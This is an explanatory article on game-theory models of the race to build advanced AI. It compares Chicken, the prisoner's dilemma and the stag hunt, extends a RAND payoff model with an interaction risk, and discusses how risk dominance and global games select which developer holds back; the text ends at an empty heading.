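# Asymmetric and mixed-strategy equilibria in Chicken-type models of the AI race

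## The game of Chicken and its three equilibria

Chicken is a game-theory model of a confrontation between two sides, each of which can press on or give way. Each side most wants to press on while the other gives way, and both fare worst if neither gives way. Some models of the race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have this structure. The sides are AI developers or states, and each chooses between developing at full speed with less care and holding back for safety. The worst outcome is the harm that follows when both hurry, such as an accident with a powerful system or the loss of control over one.

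The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) defines game theory as the study of how rational players, each acting on their own preferences, can produce outcomes that none of them intended. This possibility draws people who worry about AI to the theory. Presumably no developer wants a catastrophe, but two developers could still end up in one by each making sensible choices for itself.

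### Players, payoffs and best responses

The players in a game are the decision-makers, here side 1 and side 2. Each has two actions, race and pause, and chooses between them without seeing the other's choice. Every combination of actions gives each player a payoff, a number for how good that player considers the outcome. The payoff covers everything the player cares about, which for a developer might include its reputation or the fate of humanity as well as money.

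Here is a small example. The number before the comma is side 1's payoff, and the number after it is side 2's.

| | Side 2 pauses | Side 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 pauses** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Side 1 races** | 7, 1 | −2, −2 |

The payoffs are illustrative, and each is the expected prize minus the expected harm from haste. Game theorists often label the payoffs in games of this size R, T, S and P. R is a side's payoff if both pause (5), T if it races alone (7), S if it pauses alone (1), and P if both race (−2). A game is Chicken when T > R > S > P.

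A player's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff against a given action by the other player. If side 2 pauses, side 1 gets 5 by pausing and 7 by racing, so its best response is to race. If side 2 races, side 1 gets 1 by pausing and −2 by racing, so its best response is to pause. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for side 2.

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others, meaning that it yields the most that player can get against them. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) describes an "announcement test" for checking whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium. The set passes if nobody would want to reconsider after all the players announced their strategies at the same moment.

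We can apply that test to the four cells of the table. If both sides announce that they will pause, each wants to switch, because racing against a pausing rival would bring it 7 instead of 5. If both announce that they will race, each would rather pause and take 1 instead of −2. If side 1 announces that it will race and side 2 that it will pause, neither wants to switch, because side 1 would drop from 7 to 5 by pausing and side 2 would drop from 1 to −2 by racing. The same holds with the roles reversed. So there are two one-sided equilibria, in each of which one side races and the other pauses.

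The side that pauses is perhaps not content, since it gets 1 while its rival gets 7, and it would much prefer the reverse. It keeps pausing because switching on its own would start a mutual race, which would leave it worse off.

Both sides pausing, for 5 each, gives the largest total payoff but is not a Nash equilibrium. Holt and Roth note that one can read a Nash equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement, which each player has an interest in keeping as long as the others keep it. A promise by both sides to pause is not self-enforcing, because each would gain 2 by breaking it if the other kept it.

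So far each side has chosen one action with certainty, which is called a pure strategy. In a mixed strategy, a player chooses at random, racing with some probability and pausing otherwise. Holt and Roth give the examples of an inspector who audits at random and a poker player who sometimes bluffs. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies.

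Chicken's third equilibrium is mixed. In the example, each side races with probability 0.4, which leaves the other side indifferent between racing and pausing. If the two sides randomise independently, both race with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or about one time in six. A mutual race never happens in the one-sided equilibria, but it can happen in the mixed equilibrium without either side making a mistake.

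The one-sided equilibria depend only on the order of the four payoffs, so they would stay the same if the payoff from a mutual race were −200 instead of −2. The 0.4 in the mixed equilibrium depends on how far apart the payoffs are.

### How Chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People often describe arms races, including the AI race, as a prisoner's dilemma. Chicken differs from that game in whether a side does better by racing when its rival races. In the example above it does worse, because racing yields −2 and pausing yields 1. If a mutual race paid each side 2 instead of −2 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Racing would always be better, yielding 7 instead of 5 against a rival that pauses and 2 instead of 1 against a rival that races. Both sides would race and get 2 each, though they would get 5 each if both paused.

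The Prisoner's Dilemma is nearly as old as Nash's definition of equilibrium. Holt and Roth trace it to January 1950, when the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran an experiment at the RAND Corporation to show that the Nash equilibrium would not necessarily predict behaviour well. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, saw their payoffs on a blackboard and made up the story of the two prisoners to go with them. Players in that experiment and many later ones often cooperated to some degree. Holt and Roth think the equilibrium is still informative because it shows why such cooperation is hard to keep up.

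In a stag hunt, the obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes two hunters who set out after a stag and lose sight of each other. Neither can catch the stag alone, but either can catch a hare alone, and each prefers a share of the stag to a hare. A hunter should keep to the plan if she expects her partner to do the same, and go for the hare if she expects her partner to wander off. The race becomes a stag hunt if the payoff of racing alone falls from 7 to 4 while the payoff of mutual racing stays at 2. Each side then prefers pausing together to winning alone, and races only if it expects its rival to race.

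| | R (both pause) | T (race alone) | S (pause alone) | P (both race) | Best response to a pausing rival | Best response to a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 5 | 7 | 1 | −2 | Race | Pause |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 7 | 1 | 2 | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Pause | Race |

In a stag hunt, a player wants to match the rival, in a prisoner's dilemma, the player's best move is the same whatever the rival does, and in Chicken, the player wants to do the opposite of the rival.

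Suppose side 1 convinces side 2 that it will race no matter what. Side 2's best response in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma is to race as well, but in Chicken it is to pause, which gives side 1 a payoff of 7. A side can therefore benefit from a reputation for recklessness in Chicken, which is a worrying property in a model of AI development.

### Where the names come from

The name Chicken comes from a contest between drivers. Bertrand Russell, who knew of it only from hearsay, described it in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) as a sport of "youthful degenerates". Two fast cars drive towards each other from opposite ends of a long straight road, each keeping the wheels of one side on the white line. The first driver to leave the line loses, and the other shouts "Chicken!" in passing. Russell thought the governments of East and West had adapted from this sport the nuclear policy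 that John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, called brinkmanship. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 became the standard example. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, still analyse it as a game of Chicken, but one that the two sides play over time rather than in a single choice. *Explaining the Long Peace* records a backlash against game-theoretic models in the study of strategy and international relations. Some critics were traditional scholars who disliked treating war and peace as a mere game, but others were leading game theorists, including Oskar Morgenstern, a co-founder of the field.

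Biologists know the same game as hawk-dove. It came out of an attempt to explain why animals of one species so seldom use their most dangerous weapons on each other. Many male snakes, for instance, wrestle without using their fangs. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) looked for an explanation based on benefit to the individual animal, rather than the usual one that restraint is good for the species. They simulated contests between five types of fighter on a computer, running 2,000 contests for each pairing. A win added 60 points, a serious injury subtracted 100, and each dangerous move had a one in ten chance of seriously injuring the opponent. One type, Hawk, always fought dangerously until it won or was too badly hurt to go on. Another type never fought dangerously and fled from any opponent that did.

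For those two types alone, the average payoffs have the same order as in Chicken. A Hawk got 80 against a mild fighter, two mild fighters got 29 each, a mild fighter got 19.5 against a Hawk, and two Hawks got −19.5 each. Neither type can eliminate the other, because a mild fighter does better than a Hawk when most opponents are Hawks, and worse when most are mild. In a population with only these two types, their average payoffs would be equal at about 57% Hawks. This figure follows from the published numbers, although Maynard Smith and Price did not compute it. They were interested in the full set of five types, in which a type that fought mildly but hit back when attacked was stable.

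The mild type in that paper is called "Mouse", not "Dove". The dove belongs to a simpler version with two strategies. *Evolution and Theory of Games*, the London Review of Books' review of Maynard Smith's later book, describes this version, in which a dove fights only in ritual form and retreats from a hawk. Textbooks usually write it with V for the value of the thing in dispute and C for the cost of losing a fight. Two doves get V/2 each, a hawk takes all of V from a dove, leaving it nothing, and two hawks fight with even chances and get (V − C)/2 each on average. If C is larger than V, the game is Chicken. If V is larger than C, fighting is better than retreating even against a hawk, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

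It is unclear who chose the names "hawk" and "dove". In an interview that Web of Stories recorded in 1997, Maynard Smith said that he invented the game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when talk of hawks and doves was common. Razib Khan, in a blog post titled *The Price of Altruism*, written after he met Price's biographer Oren Harman, said that Price had suggested the terms. Price, who had become a fervent Christian, later asked Maynard Smith to replace "dove" in case readers thought Price's religion had influenced the choice, which would explain the use of "mouse" instead.

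### Why it matters that there are several equilibria

Chicken has three equilibria, whereas the prisoner's dilemma has only one, in which both sides race. In the first, side 1 races and side 2 holds back. In the second, side 2 races and side 1 holds back. In the third, each side chooses at random whether to race, so sometimes both do. Even an analyst who knows all the payoffs, and knows that both sides are rational, cannot tell which side will hold back.

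Which equilibrium they reach matters a great deal to both sides. Nash pointed out that when one player's gain is the other's loss, any two equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs, but that this need not hold in general. It does not hold in the example, where side 1 gets 7 in one of the one-sided equilibria and 1 in the other.

Game theorists have worked for decades on ways to rule out some of a game's equilibria, and Holt and Roth mention that Reinhard Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize with Nash and John Harsanyi for criteria that remove superfluous ones. But in a symmetric game of Chicken the two one-sided equilibria are mirror images, so any criterion that depends only on the payoffs and treats the two sides alike must keep both or discard both. If it discards both, the mixed equilibrium remains. It is the only one in which the sides behave identically, and it has a 16% chance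 of a mutual race.

Letting the sides adjust to each other doesn't reliably determine which equilibrium they reach either. Suppose each side reviews its policy once a month and picks the best response to what the rival did last. If both begin by racing, both switch to pausing. Each then sees a pausing rival and goes back to racing, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. Now suppose side 2 holds its review a week earlier. It switches to pausing, side 1 keeps racing because that is its best response, and they reach a one-sided equilibrium in which side 2 is the one pausing only because it reviewed first.

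Animals seem to settle which one backs down by convention. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), Maynard Smith recalls finding with Geoff Parker that a difference in size, age, sex or ownership can decide a contest without a dangerous fight, even if the difference affects neither the value of the prize nor the chance of winning. He wrote that it was almost as if the animals could toss a coin. Ownership works as a cue because both animals can tell who arrived first and each does best to follow the rule if the other does. By the same logic, the opposite rule, under which the owner leaves and the intruder stays, would be just as stable.

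## When an AI race has the payoffs of Chicken

A convention about who backs down helps only if the two sides are playing Chicken, and AI developers may not be. In Chicken, each side does better by racing if its rival pauses, and by pausing if its rival races. The first condition is easy to believe, since a developer that hurries while its rival takes care will probably finish first. The second is harder to believe, because a side that pauses while its rival races gives up much of its chance of winning, and comes out ahead only if pausing reduces the danger enough to make up for that. Pausing doesn't reduce the danger at all if one racer is enough to cause the disaster.

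### The RAND model, where one racer is enough

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a model on that assumption for the research organisation RAND. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace people on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. These correspond to pausing and racing, although a country at the baseline pace is still building AGI.

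One country finishes first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the other still finishes first with probability x < 1/2. The risk of catastrophe lowers each country's payoff by c whether one or both accelerate.

With illustrative values of A = 10, B = 0 and x = 0.2 (not RAND's), each country's expected prize is 5 if both pause. If only one races, its expected prize rises to 8 and its rival's falls to 2. The racing advantage, g = (0.5 − x)(A − B), is therefore 3, which is the lone racer's gain before subtracting the harm. Racing also gains a country 3 if its rival races, because it raises the expected prize from 2 to 5.

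The cost c affects only the comparison against a pausing rival. In that case, racing gains the country g but makes it bear c, so racing is better if c is smaller than g. Against a racing rival, the country bears c whatever it does, so racing leaves it better off by g.

| | R (both pause) | T (race alone) | S (pause alone) | P (both race) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
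| c = 4 | 5 | 4 | −2 | 1 | Stag hunt |

Abraham and colleagues describe these as two worlds. When the advantage of coming first outweighs the risk, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When the risk is larger, they are in a coordination game, where it is an equilibrium for both to pause and also for both to race. They conclude that the United States and China could cooperate in the second world, but only if each could verify what the other was doing, because in both worlds a country wants to accelerate if it thinks its rival will. Raising c to 1,000 would not change that, because a country whose rival races would still do better by 3 if it raced too, though both outcomes would be terrible.

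Their appendix says Chicken could arise if the pausing country were more likely to come first and either second place were worth more than first or the cost of acceleration were negative. They consider these conditions generally unrealistic for AGI. Under their own payoffs, the first combination doesn't produce Chicken, because if racing makes a country more likely to come second, and second place is worth more, each country still does better by racing. A sufficiently negative cost does produce two equilibria in which one country races and the other pauses. But then both countries would prefer a race to a mutual pause, which is not how anyone worried about AI catastrophe ranks those outcomes.

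They also list the fixed cost among the model's limitations. They write that the game and the players' strategies would change if two accelerating countries made a catastrophe more likely than one did, but they don't work out how.

### Letting the danger grow when both race

The change needs three quantities in place of c. Let r1 be the expected harm to both sides that side 1's racing creates by itself, and r2 the same for side 2. These are the own risks. If both race, the expected harm is r1 + r2 + k, where k is the interaction risk, the harm from a mutual race beyond the sum of the two own risks. What follows is an extension of the RAND model and not one of its results. Side 1's payoffs become:

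- T = R + g − r1 if it races alone
- S = R − g − r2 if it pauses alone
- P = R − r1 − r2 − k if both race

Racing is the better response to a pausing rival if T > R, which means g > r1. Pausing is the better response to a racing rival if S > P. The rival's risk r2 appears in both S and P and cancels, so this condition reduces to g < r1 + k. The rival faces the same conditions with r2 in place of r1. The game is therefore Chicken when r1 < g < r1 + k and r2 < g < r2 + k, which is possible only if k is positive.

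With g = 3, r1 = r2 = 1 and k = 5, the range is 1 to 6, which includes g. The payoffs are T = 5 + 3 − 1 = 7, S = 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 and P = 5 − 1 − 1 − 5 = −2, the same as in the table at the start.

The game is Chicken only if a side facing a racing rival prefers to pause. With these numbers, the harm from a mutual race must exceed 4, more than four times the harm from a single racer. If the harm is 2, a mutual race is twice as dangerous as a single racer, but it still gives each side a payoff of 3, compared with 1 for pausing alone, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At a harm of 4, both options give a payoff of 1.

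If a catastrophe is a loss of 100 for each side, ten times the value of the prize, then an own risk of 1 corresponds to a 1% chance of catastrophe. The game is then Chicken only if that chance rises from 1% with one racer to more than 4% with two. In the example, it rises to 7%.

In this notation, the RAND model has a negative interaction risk, k = −c, because each country's own risk is c but the harm from both racing is also c, rather than 2c. When a side's best action depends on what its rival does, the sign of k determines which game they are playing. The table assumes that both sides have the same own risk, r.

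| | Low g | Intermediate g | High g |
|---|---|---|---|
| k positive | Always pause | Chicken (g between r and r + k) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| k zero | Always pause | No such range | Prisoner's dilemma |
| k negative | Always pause | Stag hunt (g between r + k and r) | Prisoner's dilemma |

Whether the game is Chicken also depends on A, the value of the prize. With the risks in the example held fixed, it is Chicken as long as A is between about 3.3 and 20. At A = 25, g is 7.5 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments could agree on every risk estimate and still be in different games if one thought AGI was worth much more than the other did.

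### Is a mutual race worse than the sum of its parts?

One reason to expect a positive k is that competition may make each developer more careless than it would be alone, so each adds more to the danger when both race. A developer far ahead of a rival that has paused can stop to fix something that looks wrong, but it may be unwilling to stop if the rival is close behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this pressure among companies, where delaying a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. In the 1% example, if each of the two developers' chance of causing a catastrophe rose from 1% to 3.5%, the total would be about 7%.

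Conflict between the rivals is another possible source. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would make war more likely and AI harder to control. It would speed up the automation of warfare, leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and perhaps tempt a state that was falling behind to hand nuclear launch decisions to machines. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two states might each go to war believing they would probably win. Some of this risk plausibly requires two racers, because a state that isn't automating its forces can't get into an automated exchange with one that is, at least not on equal terms.

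But a race by one side alone could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues point to the old view, going back to Thucydides, that uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power cause wars. Few things would shift power faster than one superpower racing while the other held back. If the state that paused came to fear for its nuclear deterrent, it might strike before it was too late. War of this sort would count towards the lone racer's own risk r, and it could even be less likely in an evenly matched race. (James Fearon, whom they cite, doubts that even superintelligent AI could overcome the countermeasures that protect a deterrent. They reply that unfounded fears can also make states quick on the trigger.)

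The risk of losing control of a system may not add up in the way Chicken requires either. If the danger comes from the most advanced system in existence, a second developer close behind adds little. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the danger as depending only on how far the leading firm has moved ahead of safety. Even two separate risks combine to slightly less than their sum, because the sum double-counts the case in which both catastrophes happen. Two independent 10% chances of catastrophe give a 19% chance of at least one.

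There are reasons for k to be positive and reasons for it to be negative, depending on which catastrophe one has in mind. Chicken also requires k to be large compared with what a side gives up by pausing, and none of these arguments includes an estimate of k's size.

### When either side's system could cause the disaster

A race can also have the payoffs of Chicken without a positive k, because having to share the prize can make joining unattractive.

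*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from August 2026, starts from different assumptions than the RAND model. If nobody builds superintelligent AI, both sides get 0. If only one side builds it, there is a probability p that the system is misaligned and both sides suffer doom, a loss of D. Otherwise, the builder gets the winner's payoff W and the other side gets the loser's payoff. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first, and only the winner's system matters, because the post assumes that the first superintelligence can stop or defeat any later one.

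Racing against a pausing rival then has an expected payoff of (1 − p)W − pD, while pausing has a payoff of 0. The two are equal when p = W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that probability and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 10% if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post argues that an agreement not to build is therefore feasible at levels of risk that several heads of AI companies have publicly accepted.

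The game is never Chicken under these assumptions, for the same reason as in the RAND model. Once one side is building, the chance of doom is p, and the second side can't change it by staying out.

A variation that isn't in the post drops the assumption that only the winner's system matters. Each system that gets built causes doom with independent probability p, and the loser's payoff is 0. If the rival pauses, racing is still better when pD is less than (1 − p)W. If the rival races, pausing yields an expected payoff of −pD. Racing yields W/2 if both systems are safe, which has probability (1 − p)², and loses D with probability 2p − p². Pausing is therefore better against a racing rival when pD is more than (1 − p)W/2, so the game is Chicken when (1 − p)W/2 < pD < (1 − p)W.

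With p = 10% and W = 1, the game is Chicken when D is between 4.5 and 9. The table gives a value of D below that range, one within it and one above it. R is 0 throughout.

| D | T (race alone) | S (pause alone) | P, only the winner's system matters | P, either system can cause doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.15 (Deadlock) | −0.17 (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 6 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.15 (prisoner's dilemma) | −0.74 (Chicken) |
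| 12 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −0.75 (stag hunt) | −1.88 (always pause) |

In Deadlock, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and both prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, so there is no dilemma.

The dangers in this version are additive, or very nearly, so the Chicken payoffs in the middle row come from the prize rather than the interaction risk. A lone racer that avoids doom gets all of W, while a side that joins an existing race adds almost the same amount of danger but gets only half of W on average. In the RAND model, by contrast, somebody always builds AGI, and racing improves a country's share by the same amount whatever its rival does.

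However, this route to Chicken is narrow and depends on the loser's payoff. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. Pausing against a racing rival would then be better only if pD were above W, and racing against a pausing rival only if pD were below (1 − p)W. Both conditions can't hold at once, so there is no Chicken region. If losing is half as bad as winning is good, the region shrinks to values of D between 7.25 and 9, and it disappears once losing is about 82% as bad. A side will give way to a racer only if it can accept coming second, which doesn't fit Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

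Ordinary waste could have a similar effect. Abraham and colleagues also describe a multi-round version of their model, in which countries collect returns from incremental progress until AGI arrives. They find that cooperation is easier to sustain when those returns favour the baseline pace and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. But the returns can take any value, and some values give Chicken. Suppose AGI is nine rounds away on average and g is 3. If a country facing an accelerating rival earns over a third of a unit more per round by not accelerating too, perhaps because it avoids a ruinous spending contest, its extra returns over the nine rounds outweigh its lost chance at the prize. It would then stay out even if its own racing added nothing to the danger.

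### Racing because the catastrophe would come anyway

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that firms join a race even when they expect it to end badly. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, and the risk that AGI brings doom rises. Above a critical market size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway.

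Dziuda explained why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so when the other firms are racing, it might as well take part and hope to win. The same logic applies to the RAND payoffs. With c = 8 in the example above, each country gets −3 if both race, but a country that pauses while its rival races gets −6.

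Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, reaches a similar result for states deciding when to deploy AGI. A catastrophe would do both sides the same harm whichever of them deployed first, so the harm cancels out of the decision, and a worse catastrophe does not deter them.

This reasoning is probably more convincing when there are more racers. One of two racers can remove much of the danger by stopping, but one of ten may remove very little. Chicken is generally a more natural model of two superpowers or two leading labs than of an industry.

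The two models also differ on how rivals would respond to a promise of restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A cautious government-sponsored project could have the same effect. In Chicken, the best response to a rival that has committed to pausing is to race, so anyone who recommends unilateral restraint as an example to others is assuming that the race isn't Chicken.

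In their model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford safety as well as speed.

### The dispute over which game the race is

The prisoner's dilemma is still the usual description of the AI race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies it to the American labs, whose employees were petitioning for a coordinated slowdown while the companies and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would cede the lead to China. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each sabotages the other in equilibrium,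 and then adds further dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that people who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes the payoffs. It argues that they may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

Others call the AI race a stag hunt or something close to one. Katzke and Futerman (2025) prefer the term "trust dilemma". They start from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that the same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it could lead to war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. A state that believed this would want to pause if it could trust its rival to do the same. Boris Babic and Brian Wong (Fortune, 2026) base their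 case on the gains from cooperation, including avoiding an escalation neither side wanted. Katja Grace argued in TIME in 2023 that the comparison with a classic arms race fails because the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium.

Nearly all of this argument is about the first of the two comparisons, whether a side would still want to race if its rival paused. The second, whether it should race if its rival does, gets much less scrutiny. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt it should, but that isn't obviously right on the premises of people who model the race as a stag hunt. If states put survival first and a mutual race is what threatens it, a state whose rival has started racing might do better to stay out and accept second place. That depends on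 how much danger it could avoid by staying out and what it would suffer as the loser.

How a model accounts for risk can also change the game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which an unsafe player gets 2.4 in a round against a safe player and 2 against another unsafe one, while two safe players get 1 each and a safe player facing an unsafe one gets 0.6. Each round on its own is a Deadlock. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping that loss. If the risk of the loss is above about 13%, both players do better when both are always safe than when both are always unsafe.

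Fewer researchers argue for modelling the AI race as Chicken. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, a set of test scenarios for language models, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) give capability races as their example of a prisoner's dilemma and brinkmanship as their example of Chicken. They used a language model to match entries from a large catalogue of AI risks to six simple games. The 604 risks that involved strategic interaction between several parties matched about three games each on average. This is partly because the instructions allowed multiple matches, but it also suggests that a verbal description of a risk is seldom enough to identify a single game.

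The fullest case for including Chicken comes from an older paper, *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), a student essay from Yale. It models two states that can either cooperate in a joint regime for developing AI or defect from it. It assumes that the chance of harmful AI is highest if both defect, because each would skimp on safety to get ahead, and lowest if both cooperate. In its Chicken example, both states think that AI developed alone is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and value the benefits slightly above the harms. Each state gets 3.6 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4.1 and the other gets −0.9.

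Those payoffs imply a benefit of 10 and a harm of 9. Going it alone is worth half of 10 minus half of 9, or 0.5, and a lone defector adds this to the 3.6 it still receives from the regime. If the other state has left, defecting brings the regime down, so the second defector gains 0.5 but loses 3.6. The example is Chicken because a state gains from defecting only while the other state keeps the regime going. The dangers from the two defectors add up here, with no interaction risk.

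The essay nevertheless argues that Chicken is likely to be rare in AI development, because Chicken is played in a single moment, whereas states developing a technology have continuous opportunities to coordinate. The most plausible exception it offers comes late in the race, when both states have built a superintelligence, neither has released it, and neither knows whether it will be beneficial or harmful.

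## Which side restrains in the one-sided equilibria

There are two different reasons why one side might pause while the other races. In Chicken, either side could pause, and something other than the order of the payoffs has to determine which one does. But if the sides are unequal enough, there may be only one stable arrangement, and the side that pauses may not want to swap roles.

### Critical risk

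In Chicken, a side that doesn't know what its rival will do must decide based on how likely it thinks the rival is to race. Its critical risk is the highest probability of the rival racing at which it still prefers to race itself.

Suppose the rival races with probability q. By racing instead of pausing, a side gains T − R if the rival pauses and loses S − P if the rival races. The expected gain and loss balance when (1 − q)(T − R) = q(S − P), which gives:

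critical risk = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P))

With payoffs of 7, 5, 1 and −2, this is 2/(2 + 3) = 0.4. That is also the probability with which each side races in the mixed equilibrium.

Substituting the quantities behind the payoffs gives T − R = g − r_i and S − P = r_i + k − g. These sum to k, so side i's critical risk is (g − r_i)/k. The rival's own risk cancels, as it did in the conditions for Chicken. Critical risk is higher when a side has more to gain from racing and lower when its own racing is more dangerous.

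Now suppose side 1 is the more dangerous developer, perhaps because its safety team is weaker, and its own risk is 2 instead of 1.

| | Side 2 pauses | Side 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 pauses** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Side 1 races** | 6, 0 | −3, −3 |

The game is still Chicken, and both one-sided equilibria remain. But side 1's critical risk has fallen to (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, while side 2's is still 0.4. To race, side 1 now needs to be 80% confident that side 2 will pause, while side 2 needs to be only 60% confident that side 1 will.

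### Risk dominance

In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten proposed two criteria for choosing among a game's equilibria. Payoff dominance selects an equilibrium that both players prefer, so it can't settle Chicken, where each side prefers the equilibrium in which it races. For risk dominance, we calculate what each side would lose by switching on its own from a given equilibrium, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other.

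If side 1 is racing and side 2 is pausing, side 1 would lose 1 by switching (from 6 to 5) and side 2 would lose 3 (from 0 to −3), so the product of their losses is 3. If side 2 is racing and side 1 is pausing, side 2 would lose 2 and side 1 would lose 4, so the product is 8. The equilibrium in which side 1, the more dangerous developer, pauses is therefore the risk-dominant one.

In any game of Chicken, risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which the side with the higher critical risk races. It selects the equilibrium with the larger product of the two sides' losses from deviating alone. This product is (T₁ − R₁)(S₂ − P₂) when side 1 races and (T₂ − R₂)(S₁ − P₁) when side 2 races. The first product is larger exactly when the ratio (T − R)/(S − P) is higher for side 1 than for side 2, which is equivalent to side 1 having the higher critical risk.

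A simple model of beliefs gives the same answer as multiplying the losses. Suppose neither side knows which equilibrium to expect, and each thinks the other's estimate of the chance of facing a racer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Side 2 races if its estimate is below 0.4, so side 1 thinks there is a 40% chance that side 2 will race. That is above side 1's critical risk of 0.2, so side 1 pauses. Side 2 thinks there is a 20% chance that side 1 will race, which is below 0.4, so side 2 races.

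Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise risk dominance as roughly the best response to a uniform belief, in which a player treats the rival's actions as equally likely. This shortcut suits symmetric games in which the players want to match each other. In the example, both sides would pause under this shortcut because 50% is above both critical risks, but both pausing isn't an equilibrium.

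When the two sides are identical, the products are equal and risk dominance can't choose between the one-sided equilibria. *The Ultimate Solution to the Quantum Battle of the Sexes game* (2009) describes Harsanyi and Selten's procedure as selecting either one of these equilibria or the mixed one, and *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) finds that in symmetric Chicken it selects the mixed one. So the criterion is very sensitive to small differences. When each side's own risk is 1, it predicts a mutual race 16% of the time, but if side 1's own risk is 1.01, it predicts that side 1 will always pause, so a mutual race will never happen.

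It seems odd that so much should depend on a difference that neither side could measure. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives the best answer. It assumes that the players do not know their payoffs exactly. Nature draws the game at random from a range of possible games, and each player sees a slightly noisy version of it. The paper proves that in two-player, two-action games, as the noise shrinks, players who rule out dominated strategies step by step end up playing the risk-dominant equilibrium.

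In the example, the argument would start from cases where side 1's own risk is above 3, so that it pauses whatever side 2 does. Suppose side 1 estimates its own risk at 2.9. It knows that side 2 may have seen a figure above 3, concluded that side 1 would pause, and decided to race. At 2.9, side 1's critical risk is only 0.02, so even a small chance of this would make it pause. Side 2 can work this out, so it is more willing to race when it sees 2.9, which makes side 1 pause at 2.8. A similar chain starts from cases where side 2 is the very dangerous one, and the two chains meet where the critical risks are equal.

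The result depends on knowing what the other side cares about. *Playing it Safe* (2023) explicitly leaves open whether the selection survives a change in the players' aversion to risk. In some cases it does not. Suppose side 2 in the table above gives the fall from 0 to −3 three times the weight it has there. Its critical risk is then 2/(2 + 9), or about 0.18, which is below side 1's 0.2. Side 2 therefore becomes the one that pauses, although side 1 is still twice as dangerous.

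When the sides differ only in their own risks, risk dominance reassuringly implies that the safer developer races. But a side that values the prize more can race despite being more dangerous. If AGI is worth 15 to side 1 instead of 10, its g is 4.5 and its critical risk is 0.5, even with an own risk of 2. A mistaken belief can have the same effect. A side that wrongly puts its own risk at 0.5 also has a critical risk of 0.5, and a rival that knows about this belief should pause. Both sides therefore have a reason to appear less worried than they are.

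### Conventions about who gives way

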